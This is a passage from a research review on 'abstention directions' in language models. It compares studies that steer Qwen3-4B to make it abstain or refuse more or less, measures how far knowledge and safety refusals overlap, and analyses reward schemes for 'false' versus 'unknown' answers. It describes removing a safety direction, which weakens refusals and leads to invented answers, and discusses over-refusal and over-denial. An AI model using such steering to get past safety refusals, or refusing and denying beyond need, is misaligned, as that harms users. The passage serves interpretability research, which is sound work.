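| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (invented) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Safety | A tutorial on picking a front-door lock | A tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

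For each reason, they used 64 pairs to calculate

abstention direction = average vector for the first prompts − average vector for the second

They scaled the directions to the same length and steered Qwen3-4B with each one. Adding a direction in the middle layers generally made the model abstain more, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions had no clear effect.

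The knowledge and safety directions each affected all three kinds of abstention, while the ambiguity direction affected abstention due to missing knowledge but not safety refusals. For example, when the researchers subtracted the safety direction, the model stopped admitting that it didn't recall a film character called Susie Trenton and instead invented an actress who had played her.

The directions for knowledge, safety and ambiguity were far from identical. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.190 between knowledge and safety, 0.163 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.092 between ambiguity and safety. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1, and random directions typically came within 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably real.

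Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much more overlap between knowledge and safety refusals. They compared the two in six models using 213 sets of matched prompts, and their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and that later layers specify why.

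The difference between the two studies may come from their methods. Son and colleagues reported the layer with the most overlap and kept only prompts that all six models refused. Their two kinds of prompt were also very similar. For example, they included requests for the phone number of a fictional person and of a real one. Itai and colleagues took their knowledge prompts from trivia and their safety prompts from harmful instructions, and compared directions from slightly different layers.

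Together, the results suggest a partly shared mechanism with separate parts for each reason. They don't support a single mechanism for all three, especially since Son and colleagues didn't study ambiguity. The shared part could be something like the default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude, but neither study tested this. Itai and colleagues used only two small models, and strong steering can produce effects that a direction doesn't have in ordinary use, as Che and Li found for familiarity.

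The overlap has a practical risk. Developers who suppress abstention to reduce over-refusal could weaken safety refusals too, as Itai and colleagues warn.

Neither study distinguishes denying that something exists from admitting ignorance of it. Itai and colleagues' judge recorded only whether the model abstained, so "there is no such novel" and "I don't know that novel" probably counted as the same response. An abstention direction might help a model withhold a guess, but these experiments give no evidence that it would help the model choose between those two replies.

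### Rewarding "false" and "unknown" separately

None of these training methods rewards a model for using r to tell "false" from "unknown". KARL comes closest among the 2026 methods, because its reward depends on what the model can recall. But its factual questions have known answers, so whenever the model can't find one, the reward favours "I don't know", whether or not the model should have known the answer.

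KARL's reward also wouldn't work if researchers applied it unchanged to true-or-false claims. It counts a question as known if any attempt is right, and a model that guessed "true" or "false" at random eight times would be right at least once 99.6% of the time. The reward would then penalize the answer "unknown" for nearly every claim.

Kalai and colleagues' rule could provide the missing reward if researchers chose the training claims carefully. Suppose that half of 200 claims are true, and that the model denies every claim it can't recall and loses 3 points for each mistake.

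| Kind of claim | True claims not recalled | False claims | Score for denying all of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known if true (r = 0.95) | 5 | 100 | 100 − 15 = +85 |
| Obscure even if true (r = 0.10) | 90 | 100 | 100 − 270 = −170 |

Answering "unknown" would score zero in both cases. To do well, the model would have to deny missing claims of the first kind and admit ignorance about those of the second. Researchers wouldn't need to tell it the value of r, since it would learn from the scores which kinds of fact it can expect to recall.

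The true and false claims would have to look alike, or the model could learn to reject whatever sounds odd. The set would also need real events from after the knowledge cutoff, for which r is zero no matter how important the event is.

The share of true claims also matters. If 180 of the 200 well-known claims were true, the model would fail to recall 9 of them. Denying those 9 along with the 20 false claims would score 20 − 27 = −7, so "unknown" would be the better answer even at r = 0.95. A model trained mostly on false claims could therefore learn to deny too often for users whose claims are mostly true.
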